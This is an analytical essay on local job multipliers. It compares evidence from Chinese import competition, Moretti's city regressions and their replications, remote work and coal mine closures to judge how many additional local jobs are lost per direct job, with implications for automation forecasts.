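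| What the estimate includes | Jobs lost, 1999–2011 | Additional jobs per direct job | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers that compete with imports | 560,000 | 0 | All second-order effects |
| Plus suppliers within manufacturing | 985,000 | 0.8 | Other suppliers, customers, spending, new jobs elsewhere |
| Plus suppliers outside manufacturing | 1.98 million | 2.5 | Customers, spending, new jobs elsewhere |
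| All local effects, from commuting zones | 2.37 million | 3.2 | Suppliers in other zones, nationwide changes in spending, new jobs in other zones |

The last two totals shouldn't be added together, because both include the manufacturers that lost sales to China and the suppliers near them. The difference between the totals, about 390,000 jobs, doesn't isolate spending losses either, because the commuting-zone total omits distant suppliers that the industry total includes. The 3.2 in the table is only a rough guide, because it is the ratio of results from two different methods.

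Acemoglu and colleagues consider both totals conservative because neither method captures the national fall in spending, which they expect would add to the losses. That holds if lower spending outweighed new hiring nationally, as they believe it did locally, but not if customers gained as much from cheaper inputs as Wang and co-authors estimate.

An estimate of job losses that stopped in 2007 would have missed later ones. Industries that had faced the most new Chinese competition between 1999 and 2007 kept losing jobs unusually fast from 2007 to 2011, even though imports were by then growing fastest in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers thought they had lost these markets permanently.

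### Did the jobs move to services?

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) challenges the finding that nothing replaced the lost factory jobs. It uses confidential Census Bureau records that cover private nonfarm workplaces and link each one to the firm that owns it. From 1997 to 2007, the average increase in import exposure reduced manufacturing employment by 0.55 percent a year and increased service employment, defined as everything outside manufacturing, by 0.40 percent a year. Services had more than three times as many jobs as manufacturing, so the gain was large enough to offset the loss. The estimated effect on total employment is positive but not statistically different from zero.

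About 40 percent of the manufacturing job loss came from plants that stayed open but changed their main activity. A plant that used to make electrical goods might now design and market them, while a factory elsewhere produces them. In the statistics, its whole workforce then moves from manufacturing to services. These plants cut staff on average, but many of the jobs that disappeared from the manufacturing statistics still existed. The records do not show whether the same people kept them. A plant that moved from assembly to design may well have replaced machine operators with engineers.

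The gains were also very uneven. In zones with many college graduates, including much of the West Coast and many large cities, import competition increased total employment by about 0.53 percent a year. In less educated zones that depended on manufacturing, mostly in the Midwest and South, new service jobs barely made up for the lost factory jobs. Laid-off factory workers there would have benefited little from new service jobs in other regions. Nearly all the service gains were at workplaces that paid well for their industry.

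Bloom and colleagues traced their disagreement with the earlier papers to three measurement choices. When they applied the method of *The China Syndrome* to their own data, they got much the same results. Switching to a newer industry classification moved the effect on services from negative to almost zero. Measuring imports against the size of the American market, rather than per worker, made it positive but statistically insignificant. The last and largest change was replacing shorter periods with the single decade from 1997 to 2007, which more than tripled the effect.

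They acknowledge that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong, but they have reasons for theirs. They use 1997 and 2007, for example, because both were years of a full economic census, when industry codes are most accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues had already measured imports against market size, so that choice cannot explain why the two groups disagree. But the effect on services changes so much with the years chosen that it is hard to rely much on either answer.

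One result in the new data supports the earlier papers. Using figures based on where people live instead of where they work, Bloom and colleagues found that import competition reduced the share of residents with jobs and increased unemployment, even though the number of jobs in the zone did not fall. They suggest that commuters from other zones took more of the jobs. If so, a region can keep the same number of jobs while its own residents lose work.

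In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) extended their earlier analysis to 2019 and again found little growth outside manufacturing. Import competition reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54 percent of the working-age population. A fall in the overall employment rate accounted for 86 percent of this loss, so other industries replaced only about 14 percent of it. Where employment recovered after 2010, the jobs went to new workers rather than the displaced ones, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. The 2021 paper does not settle the dispute over measurement, because its analysis starts in 2000, and Bloom and colleagues had found that using a different starting year changed the results substantially.

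### What carries over to automation

The supplier losses are the least applicable to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, outside computer manufacturing, each point of import exposure reduced the volume of goods an industry shipped by 0.86 percent. In a similar calculation for all manufacturing, employment fell by 0.75 percent. Output fell about as much as employment, and factories bought fewer parts because they made fewer products. The figure of 2.5 additional jobs per direct job therefore does not apply to a factory that automates and keeps up its output.

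The possible gains for customers apply better to automation. Like Chinese imports, automation can make products cheaper for the firms that buy them, but it can do so without driving the domestic producer out of business.

The evidence on displaced workers is relevant whatever caused them to lose their jobs. The commuting-zone studies give reason to doubt that other local employers will hire enough of them within a decade, especially in places with few college graduates. But the housing market and the trade deficit also affected the size of local job losses in the 2000s, and automation keeps more of the money in the country than imports do. A forecaster can cite these studies as evidence that local recovery may be slow, but can't use them to predict a specific number of lost jobs.

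The import studies are a better guide for a town whose factory loses its customers to an automated rival in another region. The national effect would probably be smaller, because the rival is more likely than a factory in China to buy parts from American suppliers.

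## Counting local service jobs that depend on workers' spending

The studies of Chinese imports measured the combined effect of lost spending and new local hiring, so they do not isolate the number of jobs lost because workers who lose their pay spend less. Forecasters usually estimate that number either by tracing how households spend their income or by comparing many cities to see how employment in shops, restaurants and other local services changed where factories gained or lost workers. The city comparisons also include effects other than household spending, and their results range from about 0.2 to 5 additional jobs per direct job.

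### From a lost paycheck to a lost job

Suppose a worker loses a job and the household's disposable (after-tax) income falls by $60,000 a year. The household used to spend half of that money on local services, so local businesses lose $30,000 in sales. If they employ one person for every $75,000 of sales, the loss eliminates 0.4 jobs. That ratio is realistic for restaurants and bars, where the Economic Policy Institute's figure of 13.15 jobs per $1 million works out to about $76,000 per job.

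The people who held those service jobs then cut their own spending. Each loses $30,000 of disposable income and spends $15,000 less on local services, which eliminates another 0.2 jobs. Every round of losses is therefore a fifth as large as the one before:

0.4 + 0.08 + 0.016 + … = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

Each lost job leads to the loss of 0.5 local service jobs that depended on the worker's spending. Four fifths of this loss comes in the first round, so the estimate depends mainly on what the first household earned and where it spent the money.

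| Change to the example | Jobs lost in first round | Size of each round relative to the last | Additional jobs per direct job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First worker loses $120,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| First worker loses $30,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Benefits replace a third of the first worker's loss | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Benefits replace a third of everyone's loss | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
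| Households spend 25 percent locally | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Households spend 70 percent locally | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The result falls more when the local share of spending is halved than when the first worker's pay is halved, because the local share applies again in every round. A loss that starts at 0.31 may grow toward 0.50 if people are still out of work when their benefits run out. If the first worker soon finds a job that pays $45,000 after taxes, the household is only $15,000 worse off and the result falls to 0.125.

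Like an input-output table, this arithmetic keeps wages, rents and prices fixed. In *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, Bartik and Sotherland (2019) describe an earlier model by Bartik in which these can change. In that model, the higher local costs that come with job growth reduce 0.5 additional jobs to 0.13. The model leaves out the possibility that firms become more productive when they have more neighbors to buy from, hire from and learn from, which would raise the figure.

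### Moretti's comparison of cities

Moretti's 2010 estimate of 1.59 additional jobs does not start from household budgets at all. It comes from US census data on 464 observations, each of them one metropolitan area over one decade, either 1980 to 1990 or 1990 to 2000. Moretti treated manufacturing as the tradable sector and almost everything else outside government as nontradable, and estimated the equation

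growth in nontradable jobs = α + β × growth in tradable jobs + decade effect + error

Growth here is the change in the logarithm of employment, which is close to the percentage change for small changes. The key number, β, is the percentage growth in nontradable jobs associated with 1 percent growth in tradable jobs.

A simple comparison would overstate β if, for example, a well-run city government attracted both factories and restaurants. Moretti therefore used a shift-share instrument, which weights each industry's national job growth by its initial share of the city's manufacturing jobs.

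Suppose half of a city's manufacturing workers make aircraft and half make textiles. If aircraft employment grows by 10 percent nationally and textile employment falls by 30 percent, the prediction for the city is a 10 percent fall in manufacturing employment, regardless of what its government does. Using this prediction as an instrument reduced the estimate from 2.63 additional jobs to 1.59, according to van Dijk, who obtained Moretti's files and reproduced the result exactly.

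In Moretti's regression, β is about 0.34, so when a city's manufacturing jobs grow by 10 percent, its nontradable jobs grow by about 3.4 percent. His cities had about 4.7 nontradable jobs for every manufacturing job. In a city with 100,000 manufacturing jobs and 473,000 nontradable jobs, that growth adds 10,000 manufacturing jobs and about 15,900 nontradable jobs, or 1.59 for each new manufacturing job. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.1.

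Household spending alone is unlikely to account for Moretti's estimate of 1.59. In the worked example, the result would be only 1.33 even if everybody spent every dollar on local services. Moretti's nontradable sector also includes the law firms, cleaners and haulers that sell to factories, so the estimate counts local supply-chain jobs as well. A forecaster who adds 1.59 to a separate estimate of supplier losses would count some jobs twice.

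The instrument also doesn't separate declines in an industry's national employment by cause, so Moretti's estimate averages over the effects of imports, weak demand and automation. This makes it somewhat more relevant to automation than an estimate based only on plant closures, but it doesn't provide a separate figure for automation.

### One study, several answers

In the 2015 replication, van Dijk changed several of Moretti's choices, first separately and then together.

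| Change to Moretti's method | Additional jobs per direct job |
|---|---|
| None | 1.59 |
| Weight each city by its size at the start of each decade | 1.49 |
| Leave the city itself out of national industry growth | 1.38 |
| Redefine the two sectors and use job ratios from both decades | 1.03 |
| All of these | 0.84 |

Moretti had weighted both decades by employment in 1990, the end of the first decade, so cities that grew quickly in that decade counted for more in it. The second change addresses a flaw in the instrument, which is supposed to use national growth to predict each city's growth from outside events. New York had 9 percent of all tradable jobs in 1980, so a boom there raises the national growth rate used to predict New York's own growth.

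Van Dijk's largest change was to redefine the sectors, moving services that sell far beyond their own city, such as New York finance, into the tradable sector and taking farming and mining out of the nontradable one. Moretti had also used only the 1990 ratio of nontradable to tradable jobs. Manufacturing had shrunk since 1980, so this ratio was higher than the 1980 one and produced a higher multiplier. Van Dijk's multiplier of 0.84 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.4, which overlaps with Moretti's.

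Van Dijk's other versions of the study give conflicting estimates. An earlier working paper, *Local Employment Multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2014), arrived at 1.02 and attributed the gap with Moretti's estimate to five "perfunctory assumptions" of Moretti's. The journal article, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017), put the figure at 1.6 to 1.7, close to Moretti's. Van Dijk describes this result as robust to different ways of measuring sector growth, but the abstract doesn't explain why the estimate had doubled since 2015. *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data* (van Dijk, 2018) used several estimators, two data sets and different definitions of tradable industries. Its total multipliers ranged from 1.17 to 1.93, or 0.17 to 0.93 additional jobs, which does not overlap with the range in the 2017 article,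 although both articles were peer-reviewed.

Gerolimetto and Magrini (2015), in *A spatial analysis of employment multipliers in the U.S*, show how much the definition of a tradable job can matter. They studied 123 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2010 and found a β of 0.62, almost twice Moretti's. Yet they found only 0.53 additional jobs for each new tradable job, because they had classified so many services as tradable that there were just 0.86 nontradable jobs for each tradable one.

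Under their definition, the same city of 573,000 jobs has about 308,000 tradable jobs and 265,000 others. Growth of 10 percent in the tradable sector adds 30,800 tradable jobs and about 16,400 others. The number of extra local service jobs is almost the same as in Moretti's version, but it takes three times as many direct jobs to produce them. Anyone who uses one of these multipliers should therefore count direct job losses by that multiplier's definition. Moretti's 1.59 applies to manufacturing jobs, not to every job whose product leaves the region.

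Gerolimetto and Magrini also found that growth in the tradable sector of one metropolitan area raised service employment in nearby ones. A single-city estimate misses those jobs because some people live in one city and work in another, and some drive to the next city to shop.

Bartik and Sotherland also point out that a constant β cannot be right for every city if each factory job supports about the same number of service jobs everywhere. A β of 0.34 would mean 0.34 additional jobs for each factory job in a town with equal numbers of manufacturing and other jobs, but 3.4 in a city where other jobs outnumber manufacturing ten to one. The household arithmetic gives no reason to expect a tenfold difference. The figure of 1.59 describes the average city in the sample and may be far off for the factory towns where people most often want to use it.

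### Estimates from yearly data

Bartik and Sotherland avoid the conversion by comparing a region's total job growth with the growth predicted from its industry mix. They used yearly data on 979 industries in 691 commuting zones from 1998 to 2016, and included lags to follow the effect over time. They found 0.49 additional jobs per direct job in the first year, 1.03 after two years and 0.61 after five.

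The figure probably rises at first because shops and suppliers take time to expand, and later falls because wages and rents go up. These figures give more weight to zones with more jobs. When every zone counts equally, the five-year figure is 0.34. Both the weighted and unweighted figures include jobs at suppliers as well as jobs that depend on household spending, minus any jobs lost to higher local costs.

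Bartik and Sotherland object that Moretti's method misses some of those lost jobs. In their example, a new plant brings 1,000 jobs to a city, but higher wages and land prices cause other manufacturers there to cut 250. The remaining gain of 750 manufacturing jobs supports 750 service jobs. Moretti's method compares the 750 service jobs with the 750 manufacturing jobs and finds one additional job per direct job. But the city has gained only 1,500 jobs from a plant with 1,000, so the figure that matters to its government is 0.5 additional jobs per plant job. Moretti's method could also give too low a figure if the new plant attracted other manufacturers.

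They also tested the effect of using broad industry categories, as many earlier studies do. Grouping their 979 industries into 87 broad ones raised the long-run estimate from 0.56 to 0.78 additional jobs in otherwise identical regressions. A region with many fast-growing broad industries also tends to have the fast-growing parts of each one, and the estimate based on broad categories wrongly includes that extra growth in the multiplier effect.

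The second test replaced the yearly model with single ten-year periods, as Moretti and many others use. With the same data and regions, changing only the dates gave results that ranged from an offsetting gain of 0.10 jobs per direct job lost, for 1998 to 2008, to 0.60 additional jobs lost, for 2005 to 2015.

For an average US job, about 0.5 additional jobs seems a better starting point than 1.59. The yearly model uses more detailed data and accounts for jobs lost to higher local costs. Its long-run results are close to those of the worked example, but this is partly a coincidence, because the example leaves out suppliers and cost changes.

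Moretti and Thulin compared 51 Swedish regions between 1995 and 2007 and estimated that each new tradable job added 0.48 jobs in local services, less than a third of Moretti's US figure. They suggest that Swedes move between regions less readily than Americans and have more generous unemployment insurance, so employers in a growing city find it harder to recruit service workers and wages rise instead.

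But some of the gap may come from the method. For Sweden they related changes in the number of jobs directly, instead of converting from percentages as Moretti did. They also left out Stockholm, which is too large for the instrument to work well, and the multiplier was considerably larger when they included it. The multiplier was 0.77 when they counted only private employment.

### Do high-wage jobs support more local jobs?

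In the household arithmetic, layoffs of higher-paid workers eliminate more local service jobs, because doubling the lost income doubles the lost jobs. Moretti and Thulin add that richer households spend a larger share of their income on personal services, most of which are local. But people with high incomes also usually save a larger share, and someone with savings can keep going to restaurants for a while after a layoff.

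The statistical evidence that more educated or better-paid workers support more local jobs is weaker than the theory. In 2010, Moretti estimated 2.5 additional jobs for each tradable-sector worker with some college education and 1.0 for each worker without. The standard errors were 1.54 and 0.99, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and the two are not clearly different from each other. Van Dijk rejected the difference in 2014 as a product of the flawed instrument. The 2015 replication produced estimates of 1.46 and 0.56, which were also too imprecise to tell apart. But the 2017 article found 2.0 to 2.3 additional jobs for each high-wage worker and no significant effect for low-wage workers.

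The 2015 replication also found an arithmetic error in Moretti's estimate that each less-educated worker in the tradable sector supports 3.3 less-educated service workers. When converting β into jobs, Moretti had multiplied by the size of the whole nontradable sector instead of its less-educated part. Correcting the error lowers the estimate to 1.6.

Other studies mostly find a higher multiplier for well-paid work. In Sweden, Moretti and Thulin found about three additional jobs for each tradable worker with a university-level education and no clear effect for other tradable workers. In the United States, Osman and Kemeny found that better-paying tradable industries support more local jobs. They also found that manufacturing supports no more than the average tradable industry, so a factory job has no extra effect on local shops beyond that of its pay.

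The largest estimates are for high-tech industries. Moretti estimated 4.9 additional jobs for each high-tech job. *Local Multipliers in the High-Technology Sector* (2022), by the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, the research arm of a business association, applied Moretti's approach to data for 1999 to 2019 and estimated 4.4. *Local high-tech job multipliers in Europe* (Goos, Konings and Vandeweyer, 2018) found up to five additional jobs in less-skilled local services for each worker in a high-skilled occupation.

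Household spending cannot plausibly explain numbers this large. Using the sales and spending figures from the worked example, each tech worker would need more than $500,000 of disposable income to support 4.4 additional jobs. The Bay Area report also credits clustering, in which technology companies attract other technology companies and the lawyers and service firms that work for them.

Bartik and Sotherland found a smaller effect. When they defined high-tech broadly enough to include car manufacturing, each high-tech job led to 0.97 additional jobs, and each job in other industries led to 0.16. With narrower definitions, they found no significant difference between the two groups. In regions that already had many technology firms, the high-tech figure approached 2.

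A forecaster can reasonably assume that losing a well-paid job harms the region more than losing a badly paid one, roughly in proportion to the lost local spending. Multiplying every automated programming job by 4 or 5 is much less reasonable. If a software company replaces an engineer but stays in the city and keeps growing, the cluster and the lawyers who serve it remain, and only the jobs that depended on the engineer's spending are directly at risk.

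### What happened when office workers stayed home

The pandemic suddenly separated high-wage workers from the businesses that served them. In *The Geography of Remote Work*, Althoff, Eckert and colleagues (2021) studied workers in information, finance, professional services and corporate management, where about 79 percent of jobs can be done remotely. They compared ZIP codes in the same commuting zone in the same month, so that differences between cities in lockdowns or infection rates would not explain the results.

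In April 2020, visits to restaurants, hotels, barbers and similar businesses fell everywhere, but they fell by 13 percentage points more in ZIP codes where the share of such workers among residents was 10 points higher. Spending fell by about 10 points more in counties where that share was 10 points higher. In January 2021, the gaps were still about 8 points for visits and 10 points for spending. Controlling for local Covid cases hardly changed the results, though affluent residents may also have been more cautious about going out.

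By January 2021, workers outside these four industries in the densest commuting zones accounted for almost 60 percent of all working hours lost in the United States, although they made up only 41 percent of the workforce. Similar workers in less dense places lost fewer hours. This comparison is less convincing as evidence about spending, because dense cities also differed in their restrictions and dependence on tourism.

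Most of this evidence is about the neighborhoods where professionals live. Althoff and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they sorted ZIP codes by who worked there instead of who lived there. *Think Bigger About Remote Work* cites an estimate by the economists Barrero, Bloom and Davis that fewer days at the office would reduce spending in major city centers by 5 to 10 percent, not counting the effect of people moving away.

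Downtown businesses lost sales when employees began working remotely, but most of those employees kept their salaries and spent some of the money elsewhere. De Fraja, Matheson and colleagues (2025), in *Remote working and the new geography of local service spending*, describe remote work as changing where demand is located. A café near the office may lose a customer whom a café near home gains. When software replaces an office worker, the downtown café still loses the customer, but the household also has less money to spend near home.

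Each worker spends little near work, but that spending is concentrated in a small area. Suppose an office worker spends $15 a day near work on 230 days a year, or $3,450. At $75,000 of sales per job, that supports about 0.046 jobs, so 1,000 workers support about 46. This spending is already included in the $30,000 in the worked example. An estimate for the whole metropolitan area could have the correct total without showing that a few blocks would lose most of their lunch trade.

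### Growth and decline

Most of these studies describe the multiplier as the jobs a region gains when it attracts an employer. Automation forecasters use the same number to estimate losses. The studies' data include job losses as well as gains. Tradable employment fell overall in van Dijk's US sample between 1980 and 2000 and by 8 percent in Sweden between 1995 and 2007, and Bartik and Sotherland's data include the collapse in manufacturing after 2000.

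These regressions include declining regions, but they don't test whether decline works differently from growth, because each fits a single slope to both gains and losses. If 100 new jobs created 80 others but 100 lost jobs eliminated only 30 others, the estimate would fall somewhere in between. The same practice appears in research on government budgets, where What Works Growth's *Local multiplier effects of changes in public spending* (2025) covers studies of both stimulus and cuts and defines the multiplier identically for the two.

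There are reasons to expect layoffs to eliminate fewer local service jobs than an equal amount of hiring creates. A growing city needs construction workers to build houses for newcomers, and a shrinking city has no equivalent loss. Benefits and savings help laid-off workers keep spending, while nothing comparable holds back spending by new hires. A restaurant may also keep its staff through a bad year, although it may then close and eliminate more jobs than its lost sales alone would suggest.

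Other mechanisms could make losses larger. Falling wages and rents might attract new employers, but the fall may be slow because firms are reluctant to cut pay. The multiplier also seems to be larger where unemployment is high. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* reports this pattern for US cities, and Bartik and Sotherland found a modest effect, with a long-run multiplier about 0.1 jobs higher in a region with a clearly below-average employment rate. In a growing region, this is probably because employers can hire without bidding up wages. If the region is shrinking, high unemployment would make it harder for laid-off service workers to find other jobs. But the gains from growth went mainly to people who moved in from other regions, so reversing them would not necessarily leave the same number of residents unemployed.

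The import studies provide a partial check. Acemoglu and colleagues' confidence interval for unexposed local services allows a loss of at most about two thirds of a job for each exposed job lost. That is compatible with the 0.5 from the household arithmetic but not with Moretti's 1.59. The comparison is rough because their exposed industries already include some service suppliers that Moretti would have counted among the additional jobs. Coal regions allow a more direct comparison of gains and losses because many went through a boom and then a bust.

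## What happened to other jobs when coal mines closed

Coal mines sell most of their output outside the region, and many of their booms and busts are caused by distant events, such as an oil embargo or a fall in the price of natural gas. Geology determines which counties have coal. Economists can therefore compare counties hit hard by a change in coal demand with similar counties nearby, without worrying much that local restaurants or politics caused the change.

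### Boom and bust in Appalachia, 1970 to 1989

In *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2004), Black, McKinnish and Sanders studied Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. New regulations raised the real price of coal by 28 percent between 1969 and 1970, and the oil embargo raised it by 44 percent between 1973 and 1974. By 1983 oil was cheaper, new mines had opened in the western United States, and better mining technology had reduced the need for miners. The economists compared 32 counties that got at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969 with 139 counties of roughly similar population that had no coal to mine.

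Mining employment in the coal counties grew by 6.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1977 and shrank by 7.8 percent a year from 1983 to 1989. Employment outside mining grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the comparison counties during the boom and 0.9 percentage points a year slower during the bust. From 1978 to 1982, when the price of coal was fairly stable, total employment grew at almost the same rate in both groups, which suggests that the comparison counties are a reasonable baseline.

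Each mining job gained during the coal boom added 0.17 jobs in construction, retail and services, and each mining job lost during the bust eliminated 0.35 jobs in those sectors. The effect on manufacturing jobs was close to zero in both periods. Factories lost few workers to the mines during the boom and hired few laid-off miners during the bust.

These figures are low partly because they come from year-to-year changes, so they mostly miss jobs that shops cut a year or two after the miners lost theirs. When Black and colleagues used five-year changes, the figures rose to 0.72 additional jobs in the boom and 1.10 in the bust. They mention these results only briefly, to compare them with an older study, and give no margin of error.

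Either way, the bust had a larger effect per mining job than the boom. The difference between the annual estimates could be due to chance, since each has a standard error of 0.09. Still, the coal results don't support the idea that layoffs eliminate fewer local jobs than the same amount of hiring creates.

Black and colleagues think migration is a likely reason for the gap between boom and bust. Compared with the other counties, the number of men in the coal counties who were in their twenties in 1970 grew by roughly 10 percent over the next decade, while the number who were in their twenties in 1980 fell by about 15 percent. People who leave stop spending money there. Construction may also play a part, because houses built during the boom remain in the bust and no more are needed. But the gap remained when the economists left construction out.

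### The closures of 2011 to 2016

In *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026) examined a later bust in much of the same region. Fracking had made natural gas cheap, and power plants switched to it from coal. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of active mines in 120 Appalachian counties fell from 673 to 307, and the number of mine employees fell from 38,573 to 16,593. The economists compared the 81 counties that had fewer mines in 2016 than in 2011 with the 39 that did not. The two groups had similar trends in the decade before 2011.

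| Change relative to counties without net closures | By 2016 | By 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −4% | −6% |
| Wages and salaries | −8% | −10% |
| Economic output | −14% | −17% |
| Unemployment rate | +0.9 points | +0.6 points (not significant) |

Unemployment fell after 2016 because the labor force (people working or looking for work) shrank, not because the job market recovered. This matters when reading other research on mine closures. In *Spatial-temporal dynamics of employment shocks in declining coal mining regions*, Mark, Rafaty and Schwarz (2022) measured effects on the unemployment rate, which according to Nason and colleagues returned to normal within two years. However, Mark and co-authors found no effect on the size of the labor force, so their findings conflict with those of Nason and colleagues.

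Employment in mining itself fell by 31 percent. The other significant declines were in administrative, support and waste services (16 percent), transportation and warehousing (13 percent), finance and insurance (9 percent) and retail (6 percent). Nason and colleagues suggest that the first three of these industries may have served the mines directly, while shops lost customers. The percentages don't show which kind of loss was larger, because a 6 percent fall in retail can eliminate more jobs than a 13 percent fall in transportation if many more people in the county work in shops than in trucking.

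They estimate that 0.6 additional jobs were lost per coal job after five years and 1.0 after ten. The ten-year figure is roughly triple the 0.35 from the 1980s bust.

### Did the multiplier really triple?

The multiplier of 0.35 covers job losses within a year, while the multiplier of 1.0 covers losses over a decade. Over five years, the multiplier seems to have fallen, from 1.10 in the 1980s to 0.6 in the 2010s. The older study counted only jobs in construction, retail and services, while the newer one counted all jobs outside coal. Adding trucking and finance to the older figure would probably widen the gap.

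The newer figure has a problem of its own. Nason and colleagues estimated the equation

change in total jobs = constant + μ × (coal jobs in 2011, if the county had net closures) + β × total jobs in 2011

and found μ to be −1.6 for 2011 to 2016. They read this as one coal job and 0.6 other jobs lost. But the equation uses all the coal jobs that existed in 2011, including those that survived. Suppose a county had 1,000 coal jobs in 2011, and by 2016 it had lost 570 of them and 1,600 jobs in total. The equation gives 0.6 additional jobs, since 1,600 is 1.6 times 1,000. Yet 1,030 other jobs disappeared along with 570 coal jobs, which makes 1.8 additional jobs per coal job lost. The 57 percent loss in this example is the actual figure for the region.

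The study's other results point to a number lower than 1.8. In the average county with closures, coal provided 4.7 percent of all jobs in 2011. Losing 57 percent of those jobs would by itself have reduced employment by 2.7 percent, but employment fell by about 4 percent. The difference equals only 0.5 additional jobs lost per coal job lost. This calculation treats every county equally, while the equation gives more weight to counties with many coal jobs, which may have been losing other jobs for unrelated reasons. A fair summary of the study's findings for the first five years is a range of 0.5 to 1.8 additional jobs lost.

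The increase from 0.6 to 1.0 in the second five years is also a doubtful measure of slow-moving damage, because that period includes the pandemic. When Nason and colleagues ended the comparison in 2019, employment was down 4 percent, the same as in 2016. The fall reached 6 percent only by 2021.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Black and colleagues compared coal counties with counties that had no coal, while all 120 counties in the newer study had mines. If lower demand for coal also hurt the 39 counties without net closures, the newer study would understate the damage. This error is probably small for jobs, since the other 81 counties lost an average of 249 mining jobs each, which leaves only about 1,800 of the region's losses for the 39. It may be larger for unemployment, which rose in counties bordering those with closures. Some of the laid-off miners probably lived there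 and commuted.

### Miners' pay and the end of coal

Nason and colleagues offer two explanations for a larger multiplier. The main one is that coal jobs paid more than other local jobs. Across US counties with coal workers, the average coal job paid 53 percent more in 1986 and 102 percent more in 2011.

Losing better-paid jobs should hurt local businesses more, but the effect is too small to triple the multiplier. A miner's wage rose from 1.53 to 2.02 times other local pay, an increase of 32 percent. If spending losses rise in proportion, the 0.35 additional jobs lost become 0.46. If every laid-off miner takes an average local job, the household loses only the mining pay premium. That premium nearly doubled, which would raise the figure to about 0.67. Higher pay also can't explain losses at firms that served the mines.

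The size of the premium is also uncertain. *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country* (Kraynak, 2025) reports that in 2007 the average mining job in the coal counties it studied paid only about 20 percent more than the average job. That figure covers all kinds of mining and includes counties outside Appalachia, which may explain some of the difference.

There is better evidence that the miners themselves lost a great deal of income. In *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal*, Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2025) used tax records to follow individual workers. Compared with similar workers, people who had worked full-time in coal before the bust lost the equivalent of 1.6 years' earnings between 2012 and 2019. In years when they worked outside the industry, they earned 30 percent less than the comparison group.

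The other explanation is that people saw the decline of the 2010s as more permanent than the bust of the 1980s. A hardware store owner may stay open through a few bad years if they expect coal to recover, but close if they don't. Nason and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it were right, the five-year multiplier should also be larger for the 2010s than for the 1980s, but the published figures don't show this. The earlier bust may also have weakened some counties. *Selective Migration and Regional Decline* (Krause 2025) found this for counties that had lost many college graduates.

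### A separate estimate from power-plant demand

Mines sometimes close for local reasons, such as rising wages or depleted seams. To exclude these causes, Kraynak modeled which power plants would run in each hour at each year's fuel prices. He then calculated how much coal they would burn and assigned that demand to the counties that had supplied each region's plants from 2002 to 2007. The study covers nearly all US counties with coal mines and uses five-year changes between 2007 and 2017. Lower demand from power plants explains about 83 percent of the fall in the number of miners over that decade.

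Kraynak estimates that either 0.37 or 0.69 additional jobs were lost for each mining job lost, depending on who counts as a miner. The total loss is the same in both cases. The 0.37 figure uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which count everyone in the mining industry. The mine safety agency's data, as Kraynak used them, include only miners at coal mines, so other mining jobs count as additional and the figure rises to 0.69.

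| Estimate over five years | Additional jobs lost per direct job | Which jobs count |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, 1980s bust | 1.10 | Construction, retail and services |
| Nason and colleagues, as published | 0.6 | All jobs outside coal, per coal job in 2011 |
| Nason and colleagues, per coal job lost | about 0.5 to 1.8 | All jobs outside coal |
| Kraynak, broad count of miners | 0.37 | All jobs outside mining |
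| Kraynak, narrow count of miners | 0.69 | All jobs except coal miners |

Most of the additional job losses in Kraynak's study were in transportation and utilities, which haul or burn coal. The effects on manufacturing employment and on local services as a whole were not statistically different from zero. Locally oriented industries lost $214 in pay per resident for every $1,043 lost in mining, and about 65 percent of that was in industries that deal directly with coal. The other local industries, including shops and restaurants, lost about 7 cents in pay for each dollar lost in mining.

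The study may understate the effect of mine closures in a region where miners have fewer alternatives. In neighboring counties without coal mines, employment in mining and drilling rose as coal declined, and Kraynak suggests that some miners moved into oil and gas.

### British factories hired, German ones did not

Britain had more than 200,000 coal workers in 1981 and fewer than 6,000 in 2011. Aragón, Rud and Toews (2015), in *Mining closure, gender and employment reallocations*, compared 53 districts that had mines in 1981 with 121 others within 30 miles of one. Each closure eliminated about 1,045 men's jobs in mining and related industries but raised manufacturing employment by 1.1 percent, relative to districts without mines.

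The average mining district had about 23,300 manufacturing workers in 1981, so a 1.1 percent gain is roughly 250 jobs, or a quarter of the jobs lost at the pit. By 2011, manufacturing employment in the districts studied had fallen by more than half, so the same percentage would be nearer 100 jobs. These gains are relative, meaning factories near closed mines shed fewer workers than factories elsewhere. The estimate is only marginally significant, and there was no clear effect on total service employment.

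For each mine that closed, the number of men in manufacturing rose by 2.2 percent and the number of women fell by 1.5 percent. Aragón and colleagues argue that laid-off miners pushed down men's wages, which led factories to hire men in place of women. The published version, *Resource shocks, employment, and gender* (2018), reports the same pattern in services and effects that lasted more than 20 years. A multiplier would not show this shift from women to men because it subtracts the women's losses from the men's gains.

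Government aid to former coalfields does not seem to explain the shift in jobs from women to men, because the shift remained when the economists controlled for regional funding. But they had no census data from before 1981 to show whether mining and non-mining districts had followed similar trends.

British miners had more factories to turn to than Appalachian miners did. Manufacturing provided about 30 percent of jobs in the British mining districts, but only 15 percent of earnings in the coal counties that Black and colleagues studied. But nearby factories don't always help. Janssen, Keller and colleagues (2020) found in *Future Technology Hubs or Backwater?* that German mine closures between 1975 and 2017 reduced employment in construction, services and throughout manufacturing. The decline was largest in iron and steel, which traditionally used a lot of coal, though some of that decline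 may reflect the steel industry's own troubles.

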